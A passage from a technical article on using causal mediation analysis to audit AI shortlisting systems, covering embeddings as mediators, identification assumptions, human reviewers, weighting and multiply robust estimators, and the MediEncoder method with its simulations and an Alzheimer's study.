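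An auditor who ignored the form and applied the mediation formula to M alone would get 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is outside the range that Pearl's model allows. Measuring W therefore helps even when it does not determine the split between direct and indirect effects. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* reports a similar result from real data, with drug toxicity as the confounder. Bounds that accounted for toxicity were narrower than bounds that ignored it, although they still included zero.

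For a continuous W, such as months out of work, Andrews and Didelez mention a condition called rank preservation. It requires that an applicant who would have fewer months out of work than another under A = 0 would also have fewer under A = 1. The auditor could then match each applicant's position in one distribution to the same position in the other. Andrews and Didelez knew of no practical study that had used this condition.

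### Combining the embedding and the form

Lai and colleagues trace violations of cross-world independence to mediators left out of the model and recommend including those mediators. As with confidence in the workshop example, holding the recorded value of W constant is not enough.

For the shortlisting system, their advice would mean treating the embedding and the form as one joint mediator, (M, W). For given values of both, the decision h(m, w) is again a constant, so there can be no mediator–outcome confounding or cross-world dependence. But the head has no other inputs, so the whole effect of −0.26 passes through the joint mediator and the direct effect is zero. The auditor can no longer tell how much passes through the embedding alone.

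A partial split is possible if W comes before the record. Nguyen and colleagues describe path-specific effects for two mediators in sequence, one through the first mediator by any route and one through the second mediator but not the first. With career breaks as the first mediator, the calculation uses the embedding an applicant would have under A = 0 if their career breaks were those they would have under A = 1. Only W(1) appears, so the joint distribution of W(0) and W(1) isn't needed. If breaks and CVs have no hidden common cause, the middle term is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The effect through breaks is then −0.14, and the effect through the embedding by other routes is −0.12.

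These figures equal the ones under monotonicity only because this head never shortlists anyone with a break, and they mean something different. When a break weakens a CV, the resulting loss counts towards the break even though it reaches the head through the embedding. The figures therefore give an auditor only part of what the encoder transmits.

The relation between M(0) and W(1) also stops mattering if the two inputs contribute separately. Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele prove that natural direct effects are identifiable when the mediator and the confounders do not interact on an additive scale, whatever type of variable the confounders are. Many heads first compute a score of the form u(M) + v(W) and then apply a cut-off. For the score,

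E[u(M(0)) + v(W(1))] = E[u(M(0))] + E[v(W(1))],

and the auditor can estimate each part from a different group of applicants. Because the cut-off brings the interaction back, an auditor could report how the gap in average scores splits, but could not apply the same proportions to the gap in places.

### A person who has read the record decides

In many organisations, the software's output goes to a recruiter, a loan officer or a doctor who can also read the record. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that researchers should treat this arrangement as the default and study predictions, final decisions and outcomes separately.

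People differ greatly in how much they rely on the software. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people given recommendations by a race-biased AI chose the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, while people without the AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested employment programmes. The model would fully determine the decision if reviewers always copied it, and the embedding would have no effect if they always ignored it.

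Between these extremes, the record affects the decision both through the embedding and through the reviewer's own reading. The reviewer's decision is Y(a, m) = r(X(a), m), while M(0) = g(X(0)). X(0) and X(1) are two possible records of the same person, so M(0) and Y(1, m) are generally related. Comparing applicants with identical records does not help, because they also have identical embeddings, which leaves no variation in M from which to learn its effect.

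*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves the corresponding result for predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a lender that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the prediction is a fixed function of the borrower's features, the data cannot be used to separate its effect from the effect of the features, because a formula that uses only the features can fit the data as well as the true one.

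Another invented example shows the consequences for natural effects. An applicant has a strong record with probability 0.6 under A = 0 and 0.4 under A = 1. The reviewer and the model both recognise every strong record, and an applicant gets a place only if both find the record strong. Y(1, M(0)) is then 1 only for someone whose record would be strong under both values of A. The share of such people can be anything from 0 to 0.4:

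| How the two possible records are related | E[Y(1, M(0))] | NDE | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 weakens some records and improves none | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| One record reveals nothing about the other | 0.24 | −0.36 | 0.16 |
| Nobody has a strong record under both | 0 | −0.60 | 0.40 |

The organisation's files would look the same in all three situations, with 60 places per 100 applicants under A = 0 and 40 under A = 1. More applicants would not narrow the range, and neither would studying the reviewers more closely, since the calculation already assumes that the auditor knows their rule exactly.

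The mediation formula gives a precise but impossible answer here. Among applicants with A = 1, everyone the model rates as strong gets a place, because the reviewer agrees. The formula therefore returns 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.60, although the true value cannot exceed 0.40. It gives a direct effect of zero and attributes the entire loss to the embedding. Both values of M occur in both groups, so checking overlap in M alone would not reveal the error.

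The most plausible of the three situations is the one in which A = 1 never improves a record. Even then, the indirect effect depends on the order of the split. It is zero if the direct step comes first and −0.20 if the embedding changes first, because an applicant with a weaker record loses the place as soon as either the reviewer or the model responds to that record.

Real decisions also have causes outside the record. In the lending example in *Decomposing Discrimination*, a lack of investment in a neighbourhood reduces residents' savings, which worsens their financial records. Biased property appraisals in the same neighbourhood separately raise the rate of refusals. In the Supreme Court study, Keith and colleagues compare a male advocate whom Justice Scalia did not interrupt with a female advocate whom he interrupted. Both used hedging phrases, but the woman also stumbled over words,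 spoke for longer and was arguing a different type of case. Any of these differences might explain the interruption, so matching the advocates on hedging would not isolate the effect of gender.

### Exceptions for additive and randomised systems

If the final outcome is a sum of points, r(X) from the reviewer and s(M) from the model, then E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[r(X(1))] + E[s(M(0))]. An organisation that stores the two sets of points separately can calculate both averages, provided nothing confounds group and record. The relation between the two possible records doesn't affect this sum, but it would matter again if the outcome were a yes-or-no allocation based on the total.

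If the organisation stores only the sum, it has to separate r from s by other means. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give conditions under which this is possible. In one of their examples, the outcome is αx + βŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ is the prediction

ŷ = γx² + ξx.

Suppose an analyst knows that the outcome is linear in x and ŷ and fits α′x + β′ŷ. To match the data, the fit must satisfy

α′ + β′ξ = α + βξ and β′γ = βγ.

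If γ is not zero, the second equation gives β′ = β, and the first then gives α′ = α. The prediction contains a curve that the direct effect of x cannot produce, so any curve in the outcome must come from the prediction. If γ is zero, many combinations of α′ and β′ fit equally well. The method depends on knowing that the direct effect is simpler than the model. That assumption is hard to defend when a person reads the CV, because their reactions may be at least as complicated as an encoder's calculations.

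The auditor needs less knowledge of this type if the predictions are partly random. If the software adds random noise to its scores, identical records can receive different scores, and the auditor can see how reviewers respond. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that in lending this would mean assigning interest rates partly at random, which regulation prevents. When they simulated outcomes from census data, including a deterministic prediction as an input made forecasts for a new model worse, but the forecasts remained accurate when the predictions were randomised.

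In the example with the strong records, randomising scores would still not let the auditor split the effect of group membership into direct and indirect parts, because it would not show which applicants would have had a strong record whichever group they belonged to. It would show that a place requires approval from both the reviewer and the model, which the auditor already knew.

### What label-free training changes

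A label-free encoder avoids one source of error because it is not fitted to past decisions. Suppose a developer fine-tuned the encoder on last year's shortlists and an auditor then analysed the same applicants. The decision about each applicant would have influenced that applicant's embedding, so part of the association between M and Y would come from the decision's effect on the embedding. An overfitted encoder might place two nearly identical CVs far apart because one recruiter had accepted the first and another had rejected the second. The auditor would then overestimate how much the embedding affected decisions.

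Auditing on new applicants also removes this error, because an encoder fine-tuned last year is a fixed function for people who apply this year, whatever labels it was trained on. For identification, freezing the encoder before the audit therefore matters more than training it without labels.

*MediEncoder* (Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami, 2026) combines both safeguards. Its method learns representations of covariates and mediators by reconstructing the original measurements, with an extra term that favors mediator representations that are predictable from the treatment and the covariates. The outcome does not appear in the training objective. The method also divides the data into four parts and never calculates an effect on the records used to train the encoder for that calculation. It still requires assuming cross-world independence and no hidden common causes of mediator and outcome. Reconstruction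 can produce a useful summary of the measurements, but it cannot add a common cause that nobody measured.

This limitation matters most when people make the final decision. An embedding from a label-free encoder may preserve traces of an applicant's schooling or health, but it cannot contain an impression the applicant made only at interview. If motivation improves both the CV and the interview, it remains a common cause of M and Y, however the developer trained the encoder.

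Bias that the head learned from past decisions used as training labels changes the size of the direct and indirect effects. This bias does not create mediator–outcome confounding, because the head is still a fixed function for new applicants. If the auditor instead uses the past decisions as Y, the decision-makers are recruiters who had read the CVs, and the auditor faces all the problems of human review. A recruiter's database may contain both the head's decisions and the earlier human ones, so the auditor has to state which decisions the analysis explains.

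### Running a model twice on an edited text

Researchers can rarely test the same person under both conditions from the same starting point. With software, an auditor can easily do this for a document if A is an edit to the text, such as a change of name:

1. Keep the original CV and make a copy with only the name changed.
2. Run the encoder on both versions to obtain M(0) and M(1).
3. Prepare the head's other inputs for each version, changing only what the edit changes.
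4. Run the head on M(0) together with the other inputs for the edited version. The result is Y(1, M(0)).

The auditor repeats these steps for every CV and averages the results. Cross-world independence is unnecessary because the auditor has both embeddings of the same document and does not have to infer one from other applicants. This works whether or not the head receives W, as long as the system does not retain information from the first run or update itself between runs. If its output is partly random, the auditor has to average over many runs.

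*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) carried out the first part of such an audit. It used 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. Language models evaluated every profile. Comparing the evaluations within each pair measures the total effect of a name. To split that effect into direct and indirect parts, an auditor also needs access to the model's internal vectors, to combine the vector from one candidate's profile with the remaining inputs from the other's. Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to the internal components of language models in 2020.

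None of this supplies the nested counterfactual for group membership. Changing the name on a CV does not show which school the applicant would have attended had they belonged to the other group, or whether they would have taken a career break. An auditor could ask a language model to rewrite the whole CV, but would then measure the effect of the rewriting rules, which might reproduce stereotypes about the group. The auditor can run h on any combination of embedding and form, but does not know which combinations would have belonged to the same person.

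For edits, the method also works with human reviewers. An experimenter can calculate the model's score for both versions of each CV and give each reviewer a randomly chosen version with a randomly chosen one of the two scores. The average judgment of reviewers who receive the edited CV with the original CV's score estimates the average of Y(1, M(0)). No reviewer has to judge the same CV twice, because the experimenter already has both scores.

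*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing reviewers who work alone with reviewers who see a prediction, with or without reasons for it, and measuring whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups than for others. Swapping the scores between the two versions of each CV would show how much of a name's effect on the final decision comes from the score and how much comes from the reviewer's reaction to the name.

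## What the embedding loses or reveals, and how effects are estimated

An auditor who studies group membership, or decisions people have already made after reading the record, cannot rely on editing CVs and usually has to estimate the direct and indirect effects from past files. The estimates depend on what the encoder keeps. If the vector omits something that affects decisions, part of the indirect effect is counted as direct. If the vector reveals each applicant's group, the files contain no comparable applicants from the two groups.

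### Relabelling the coordinates

The coordinates of an embedding are arbitrary, but natural effects through the whole vector do not depend on them. Let T be any invertible map. Suppose a developer stores M* = T(M) instead of M and changes the head so that it first undoes T. The decision for a stored vector m* is then

Y*(a, m*) = Y(a, T⁻¹(m*)).

Inserting the vector that an applicant would have under a′ gives

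Y*(a, M*(a′)) = Y(a, T⁻¹(T(M(a′)))) = Y(a, M(a′)).

The two sides are equal for every applicant, so the NDE, the NIE and the total effect are unchanged. This holds for nonlinear maps as well as rotations, as long as T⁻¹ recovers the original vector.

The effect through a single coordinate can change when the developer stores the same embedding in different coordinates. Suppose the head adds two coordinates to get a score, and an applicant's vector would be (4, 2) under A = 0 and (2, 3) under A = 1. The score falls from 6 to 5 because the first coordinate lowers it by 2 and the second raises it by 1. Now suppose the developer stores the first coordinate and the sum, so the vectors become (4, 6) and (2, 5), and the new head uses only the second coordinate as the score. The first coordinate has the same values as before, but its effect on the score is now zero instead of −2, because holding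 the other coordinate fixed now means fixing the score itself rather than the original 2 or 3. An auditor's finding that dimension 17 transmits most of a loss therefore partly reflects the developer's choice of coordinates.

The effect through a single coordinate also may not be identified, because a mediator that affects another can be a recanting witness. Abécassis and colleagues note that the joint effect through both mediators avoids this problem. Zhao, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators*, add that separating mediators requires assumptions about how they affect one another, and that researchers can rarely defend these assumptions when all the mediators measure the same process. This concern applies strongly to embeddings, because an encoder computes all its coordinates from one record.

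### What a summary leaves out

A head that receives only the embedding cannot use information the encoder has dropped, so a lossy encoder creates no direct effect in that system. Lost information can matter when people who read the record act on facts that the vector omits. It can also matter when an analyst replaces the embedding, whose several hundred numbers are hard to analyse, with a shorter summary such as a few principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most).

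Suppose the head's score is s + r, where s and r are two features of the embedding. Belonging to the group with A = 1 lowers s by 3 points and r by 2 points on average. Suppose also that r influences s, so within each group, applicants with one more point of s average half a point more of r. The analyst records s but not r.

| Calculation | Direct effect on the score | Indirect effect on the score |
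|---|---|---|
| True effects, whole embedding as mediator | 0 | −5 |
| True effects, s alone as mediator | −2 | −3 |
| Mediation formula applied to s alone | −0.5 | −4.5 |

Leaving out r moves two points to the direct path. It also makes r an exposure-induced confounder, because A affects r, and r affects both s and the score. Within a group, each extra point of s appears to add 1.5 points to the score, because applicants with one more point of s also average half a point more of r. The formula therefore attributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 points to s, and a larger sample would not correct this.

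Researchers often lose information by reducing a mediator to two categories. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* warns that this can lead them to underestimate mediated effects. The worked shortlisting example also used two categories, "strong match" or not, but lost nothing, because its head ignores everything else about the vector.

Zhao and colleagues state the general condition under which a summary is harmless. Let V = θ·M be a weighted sum of the mediators, with weights θ. The sum is sufficient if

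E[Y | A, M, C] = E[Y | A, V, C],

which means that, once the analyst knows V, the rest of the vector does not help to predict the average decision. The mediation formula then gives the same natural effects with V as with the whole vector. Many heads compute a weighted sum of the embedding and apply a cut-off, so the auditor can read θ from the software and use the head's own score as V. If a recruiter also reads the CV, the score may no longer be sufficient.

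Training an encoder by reconstruction does not guarantee sufficiency. Reconstruction favours whatever accounts for most of the variation among records, but a direction that explains much of the variation in the mediators may have little to do with the outcome, as Zhao and colleagues point out about similar summaries. Conversely, a line about a professional licence makes up very little of a CV but may determine whether a hospital can hire the applicant.

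### Records that share a vector

The simplest encoder in the FairCVdb experiment averages word vectors, so it ignores word order. "Moved from assistant to manager" and "moved from manager to assistant" produce the same embedding, and the head therefore has to treat them alike. But a recruiter who reads the phrases will treat them differently, so the decision an applicant would receive from the recruiter "if the embedding were m" has no single value, and the consistency assumption fails.

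Medical researchers have the same difficulty with coarse measurements. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses EXACT, a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone. The mediator was physical activity, which the researchers coded as "low" or "high", and the outcome was leg function. The analysis depends on the assumption that every way of reaching a given level of activity has the same effect on leg function. According to the article, this is at best approximately true.

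Suppose a recruiter shortlists 80 per cent of people who moved up to manager and 20 per cent of people who moved down to assistant, whatever their group. Among applicants with this shared vector, three quarters of those with A = 0 moved up, compared with one quarter of those with A = 1. The shortlisting rates are then

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

Careers that the encoder does not distinguish produce a difference of 30 percentage points between applicants with equal embeddings. An analyst who compared these applicants would report the difference as a direct loss and might wrongly accuse the recruiter of penalising the group. Specifying the mix of careers behind the embedding would make the counterfactual precise, but the answer for applicants with A = 1 could be 35 or 65 per cent depending on the mix.

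A more detailed encoder would separate the two careers. However, every additional detail is also a possible clue to the applicant's group.

### How much the embedding reveals about group

To estimate E[Y(1, M(0))] from past decisions, the auditor needs applicants with A = 1 whose embeddings resemble those of applicants with A = 0. The density ratio measures how well each value of the embedding represents the other group:

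w(m, c) = P(m | A = 0, c) / P(m | A = 1, c).

In the shortlisting example, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 inside the strong-match region and 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 outside it. If the auditor weights each applicant with A = 1 by this ratio, the weighted distribution of their embeddings matches that of applicants with A = 0.

Estimating the distribution of several hundred numbers directly is rarely practical. Zenati, Abécassis and colleagues (2025), in *Double Debiased Machine Learning for Mediation Analysis with Continuous Treatments*, avoid it by using Bayes' rule, which turns the problem around. With two groups, the rule gives

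w(m, c) = [P(A = 0 | m, c) / P(A = 1 | m, c)] × [P(A = 1 | c) / P(A = 0 | c)].

An ordinary classifier that predicts group from the embedding and the covariates gives the first fraction. The second equals 1 if the groups are the same size at every c. Suppose they are, and the classifier gives an applicant with A = 1 a 0.01 probability of belonging to that group. The density ratio is then 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Weighting estimators also divide by the group's share of applicants, here 0.5, so this person's decision gets a weight of 198 in an average over all applicants. If that decision is unusual, it can substantially change the estimate on its own.

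In a simple model, the embeddings in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the group means are d standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier identifies an applicant's group correctly with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted applicants that would give the same precision. It equals the actual number of applicants multiplied by e^(−d²), so it shrinks quickly as d grows.

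| Distance d between groups | Accuracy of the best classifier | Effective size of 10,000 applicants with A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | about 3,700 |
| 2 | 84% | about 180 |
| 3 | 93% | about 1 |

Small differences in many coordinates add up. If 300 independent coordinates each differ between the groups by a tenth of a standard deviation, then d² = 300 × 0.01 = 3, the best classifier is 81 per cent accurate, and 10,000 applicants give an effective sample of about 500. If each coordinate differs by a fifth of a standard deviation, the accuracy is 96 per cent and the effective sample is less than one. In both cases, plots of single coordinates would show almost complete overlap. An auditor should therefore train the classifier on the whole vector, and publish its accuracy and the largest weights beside the estimated effects.

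If an embedding reveals group perfectly, there is no overlap. No applicant with A = 1 has a vector that an applicant with A = 0 could have, so past decisions provide no information about E[Y | A = 1, M = m] at the vectors of applicants with A = 0. An encoder could come close to this by preserving the pronouns in a reference letter. If the embedding is instead independent of group given C, P(m | A = 1, c) and P(m | A = 0, c) are the same, so every ratio is 1 and overlap is complete, but the natural indirect effect is zero. An indirect effect exists only if the vector contains information about group, and that information makes the effect harder to estimate.

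Analysts often clip the predicted probabilities to limit extreme weights. Raising a probability of 0.01 to 0.05 reduces the ratio from 99 to 19. This makes the estimate more stable, but it gives too little weight to embeddings that are common under A = 0 and rare under A = 1, so the estimate may be wrong on average.

When possible, it is better to reduce the embedding to a sufficient score. Suppose one coordinate identifies every applicant's group but the head gives that coordinate a weight of zero. Overlap fails for the whole vector, but applicants from the two groups can still have the same score. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, weighting by the full ratio could be unstable when there were many mediators, whereas the method that used the score's ratio performed well across their scenarios.

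The auditor does not need overlap in the embedding if the head makes the decision from M, A and C alone, because the software returns h(m, 1, c) for any vector m, including one that no applicant with A = 1 has had. The output for such a vector still shows what the software would do, although the head was trained on no examples of that combination.

### Regression, weighting and their combination

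The difficult quantity to estimate is E[Y(1, M(0))], and the mediation formula suggests two ways to do it. Plug-in regression begins with a model of past decisions about applicants with A = 1:

μ₁(m, c) = E[Y | A = 1, M = m, C = c].

The analyst applies this model to the embeddings of applicants with A = 0 and averages the predictions. In the shortlisting example, where the model predicts 0.4 inside the strong-match region and 0.1 outside it, the average is again 0.28. When there are covariates, the analyst uses a second regression to estimate μ₁₀(c), the average prediction at each c among applicants with A = 0, and then averages μ₁₀(c) over all applicants. Zenati and colleagues recommend this second regression over modeling the mediator's distribution, particularly when the mediator has many dimensions. Any error in the model of decisions carries over directly to the estimate.

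Weighting uses the actual decisions about applicants with A = 1 and multiplies each by its density ratio. The average is

0.4 × 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.28.

This approach needs no model of the decisions, but it depends entirely on the classifier that predicts group.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, combined the two approaches in a "multiply robust" estimator. With π(c) = P(A = 1 | c), the analyst calculates the following for each applicant and then averages:

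μ₁₀(C) + [(1 − A) / (1 − π(C))] × {μ₁(M, C) − μ₁₀(C)} + [A / π(C)] × w(M, C) × {Y − μ₁(M, C)}

The first term is the plug-in estimate. The second uses applicants with A = 0 to correct errors in μ₁₀. The third uses the real decisions about applicants with A = 1 to correct errors in μ₁.

The shortlisting figures show these corrections at work. Suppose the model of decisions wrongly predicts 0.3 for every applicant with A = 1. The plug-in estimate is then 0.30, and the second term is zero. The third term averages

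0.4 × 1.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) + 0.6 × 0.67 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.02,

which brings the estimate back to 0.28. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors Y − μ₁ average zero both inside and outside the region, so incorrect weights do no harm. If the model predicts 0.3 for everyone and the analyst also sets all the weights to 1, the estimate is 0.30 + (0.22 − 0.30) = 0.22. That is simply the shortlisting rate of applicants with A = 1, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the embedding transmits none of the loss.

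Zhao and colleagues list three combinations, any one of which is enough for the estimator to approach the right answer as the sample grows:

- the model of decisions and the distribution of the mediator under A = 0
- the model of decisions and the probability of belonging to each group given C
- the density ratio and the probability of belonging to each group given C

They stress that this robustness covers errors in fitting the models but not violations of the causal assumptions. For example, a recruiter's unrecorded impression of an applicant would bias all three estimators.

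The combined estimator also works with models whose errors shrink slowly as the sample grows, because its remaining error depends on products of those errors. With 10,000 applicants, the chance error in a simple average is on the order of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Two models that are each wrong by 0.1 add an error of about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is no larger than the chance error. In general, it is enough for each model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of applicants. Many machine-learning methods can meet this condition but not the stricter n^(−1/2).

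Flexible models can also memorise the decisions they were fitted to. The errors Y − μ₁ would then be zero for the applicants used for fitting, and the third term would correct nothing. Cross-fitting prevents this by dividing the applicants into several parts, fitting the models on all parts but one, evaluating the formula on the part left out, and repeating until every part has been left out once. In Abécassis and colleagues' benchmark, multiply robust estimators and estimators with cross-fitting performed well in most of the simulated settings, which included mediators with several dimensions.

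### MediEncoder

Bo and colleagues designed MediEncoder for biomedical data in which the true mediators are a few unobserved processes, reflected in thousands of noisy measurements. Its learned vector is only a proxy for those mediators, so a poor encoder can produce estimates of the wrong effect. In the shortlisting system, the embedding is itself the mediator, because the head takes it as input.

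Let X be the raw mediator measurements, with encoder g and decoder d, and let C be the raw covariates, with encoder g_C and decoder d_C. Training makes the average of

λ₁‖C − d_C(g_C(C))‖² + λ₂‖X − d(g(X))‖² + λ₃‖g(X) − q(A, g_C(C))‖²

as small as possible, where the λs set the importance of each term. The first two terms measure reconstruction, and the third, the alignment term, measures how well a small network q predicts the mediator vector. Bo and colleagues give q a single layer of 50 units, while each encoder has layers of 300 and 200. A more powerful q could make the third term small however bad the encoders were.

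Too much alignment can make the mediator's effect hard to estimate. If q predicted g(X) perfectly, everyone with the same treatment and covariates would have the same mediator vector. The data would then have no variation from which to estimate the vector's effect, and overlap would fail wherever the treatment changed the vector. The reconstruction terms counteract this by rewarding vectors that preserve differences between individuals.

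One of the four parts of the data is used to train the encoders, another to select the λs, a third to fit the models that the multiply robust estimator uses, and the last to evaluate the formula. The parts then rotate until each has been used for every step. MediEncoder selects the λs whose vectors best predict the outcome among treated people. The outcome therefore affects the relative weights of the three terms, so the encoder is not strictly label-free.

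### Vectors with spare dimensions

Bo and colleagues require the vector that MediEncoder learns to approach ν(f), where f denotes the true hidden factors and ν is some map with a left inverse, meaning that another map can recover f from ν(f). The vector therefore does not have to equal f itself. This extends the argument about relabelling to vectors with more dimensions than there are factors. For a single factor, the map from f to (f, f²) qualifies because its first coordinate is f, but the map from f to f² does not qualify if f can be negative, since −2 and 2 both become 4. The left inverse must also be stable, so that a small error in the vector causes only a small error in the recovered factors.

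The vector's error must also shrink quickly enough, and a rate faster than n^(−1/4) is sufficient. Bo and colleagues give conditions under which this would happen, but nobody can check whether it does on real data, because the factors are unobserved. For the same reason, accurate reconstruction does not prove that the vector has kept the factors that matter for the outcome.

### MediEncoder's simulations

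Bo and colleagues simulated data from five hidden covariate factors and five hidden mediator factors, and gave the encoders seven dimensions for each set. They compared MediEncoder with a linear projection, ordinary and variational autoencoders trained separately on covariates and mediators, and IMAVAE. A variational autoencoder represents each record by a distribution of vectors. IMAVAE, the method from *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multi-dimensional and Indirectly Observed Mediators* (2023), also trains its representation to predict the outcome.

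The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimates of E[Y(1, M(0))], a measure of their typical distance from the true value. Each value in the table summarises 500 simulated datasets with 2,000 covariate measurements and 1,000 mediator measurements per person.

| People in the dataset | Linear projection | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | IMAVAE | MediEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
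| 100 | 14.63 | 24.20 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 2.01 | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 800 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

MediEncoder had the smallest error at every sample size except 100 people, where the variational autoencoder did better. With 3,000 people, the linear projection's estimates varied slightly less between datasets than MediEncoder's but were further from the truth on average. As a result, the linear projection's nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 86 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent for MediEncoder's.

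The theory predicts that the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so going from 800 to 3,000 people should roughly halve it. MediEncoder's error fell only from 0.297 to 0.290. The simulations support the claim that MediEncoder is more accurate than competing methods, but they do not show the predicted rate of improvement over this range.

Removing the alignment term raised the error from 0.30 to 0.37 with 800 people, but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.55 with 100. With 3,000 people, the version without alignment was almost exactly right on average, while the full version had a small bias but varied less. Alignment appears to add some bias but make the estimates more stable, which helps overall in most of these simulations but not all.

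### Depression, DNA methylation and cognition

Bo and colleagues then applied MediEncoder to 649 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of ageing and dementia. The treatment was a score above 5 on a 15-point depression scale. The outcome was a score from 0 to 85 on a cognitive test, with higher scores indicating greater impairment. The mediators were 3,206 measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, at sites that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's disease.

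| Effect of depressive symptoms | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.22 | 0.23 to 5.92 |
| Indirect, through methylation | 0.35 | −2.15 to 3.77 |
| Total | 3.57 | 0.73 to 5.53 |

The intervals for the total and direct effects exclude zero, although the article's text describes the interval for the direct effect as including zero. The interval for the indirect effect ranges from a moderate benefit to a harm larger than the estimated total effect, so the study does not establish whether methylation transmits any of the effect.

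After the four-way split, Bo and colleagues trained the encoder on data from only about 162 people at a time, a small sample for 3,206 measurements per person. They chose a 40-dimensional mediator vector because 40 principal components accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in methylation. That criterion does not depend on which variation affects cognition, so some of the indirect effect could have ended up in the direct estimate.

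### Alternatives to a learned vector

DeepMed (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2022) also uses neural networks in a robust estimator. According to Bo and colleagues, it protects against misspecified models but does not look for a few hidden factors behind thousands of measurements. It is closer to the general estimator described above than to a method for learning embeddings.

Zhao and colleagues' method reduces the mediators to one weighted score instead of a vector. It assumes that

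Y(a, m) = γ₀ + γa + f(θ·m) + g(C) + noise,

where f and g are unknown smooth functions and most of the weights in θ are zero. The method learns θ from the outcome, so the score reflects what predicts Y and not what varies most among the mediators. The analyst also has to account for the uncertainty in θ, and Zhao and colleagues add a correction for this. Their model is easier to interpret than an autoencoder, but it rules out any interaction between the cause and the mediator. The natural direct effect is always γ, and the two ways of splitting the total effect agree by assumption. The shortlisting system, whose direct penalty depends on the embedding, would violate this model.

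Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a trial of solanezumab, a drug intended to slow Alzheimer's disease by targeting the protein amyloid. The mediators were rates of volume change in 43 brain regions over the trial, and the outcome was change in a standardised cognitive score. They analysed 487 carriers of a gene variant associated with the disease separately from 304 non-carriers. The weighted score that combined the mediators used 10 regions for carriers and 7 for non-carriers. A region's weight in that score is not its own indirect effect, because a region can help predict cognition even if the drug does not affect that region.

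The estimated indirect effect was −0.053 standard deviations for carriers, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.188 to 0.083, and 0.045 for non-carriers, with an interval from −0.146 to 0.236. Zhao and colleagues also report that brain changes account for 62 per cent of the total effect in carriers and 40 per cent in non-carriers. Since the intervals for both total effects include zero, each percentage is a ratio of two very uncertain estimates, and the percentages are weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

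## Effects that need weaker assumptions

Natural effects are hard to identify for group membership because they link each applicant's decision under one value of A to the same applicant's embedding under the other. Researchers have defined other direct and indirect effects that avoid this link. These effects measure different things, so an auditor who switches to one changes what the result means.

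### Interventional effects

An interventional effect replaces each person's own counterfactual mediator with a random draw. Let G(a) be a draw from the distribution of M(a) among people with the same covariates C. VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins defined the following effects in 2014:

IDE = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

IIE = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

G(0) has the same distribution as M(0), but it carries no information about the person who receives it beyond C. The draw is therefore independent of Y(1, m) given C, and nobody has to assume cross-world independence. Besides consistency, overlap and the absence of cause–outcome and cause–mediator confounding, the effects require only

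Y(a, m) ⟂ M given A, L and C.

L stands for the measured exposure-induced confounders. Measuring them does not generally identify natural effects, but here it is enough:

E[Y(1, G(0))] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, m, l, c] P(l | A = 1, c) P(m | A = 0, c) P(c)

The formula uses L from people with A = 1 and the mediator from people with A = 0, so it never requires both values of L for one person. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Zhou and Wodtke (2025) estimate such averages by simulation. They fit a model for each mediator and one for the outcome, then use these to generate artificial people under the chosen combination. One version uses neural networks, so the analyst does not have to specify the shapes of the distributions.

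### Random embeddings in the shortlisting system

Take the system that shortlists every applicant with a strong match and no career break. Of applicants with A = 0, 80 per cent have no break and 60 per cent have a strong match. With A = 1 the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. The application form is L, and random draws give these shortlisting rates:

| | Embeddings drawn from A = 0 | Embeddings drawn from A = 1 |
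|---|---|---|
| Forms as under A = 0 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Forms as under A = 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

The interventional direct and indirect effects are both −0.12. If nothing confounds group with the CV or the form, the auditor can calculate them without knowing which applicants would have had a break under the other value of A. Under Pearl's model, the natural indirect effect could be anywhere between −0.12 and −0.02 because the auditor didn't know this.

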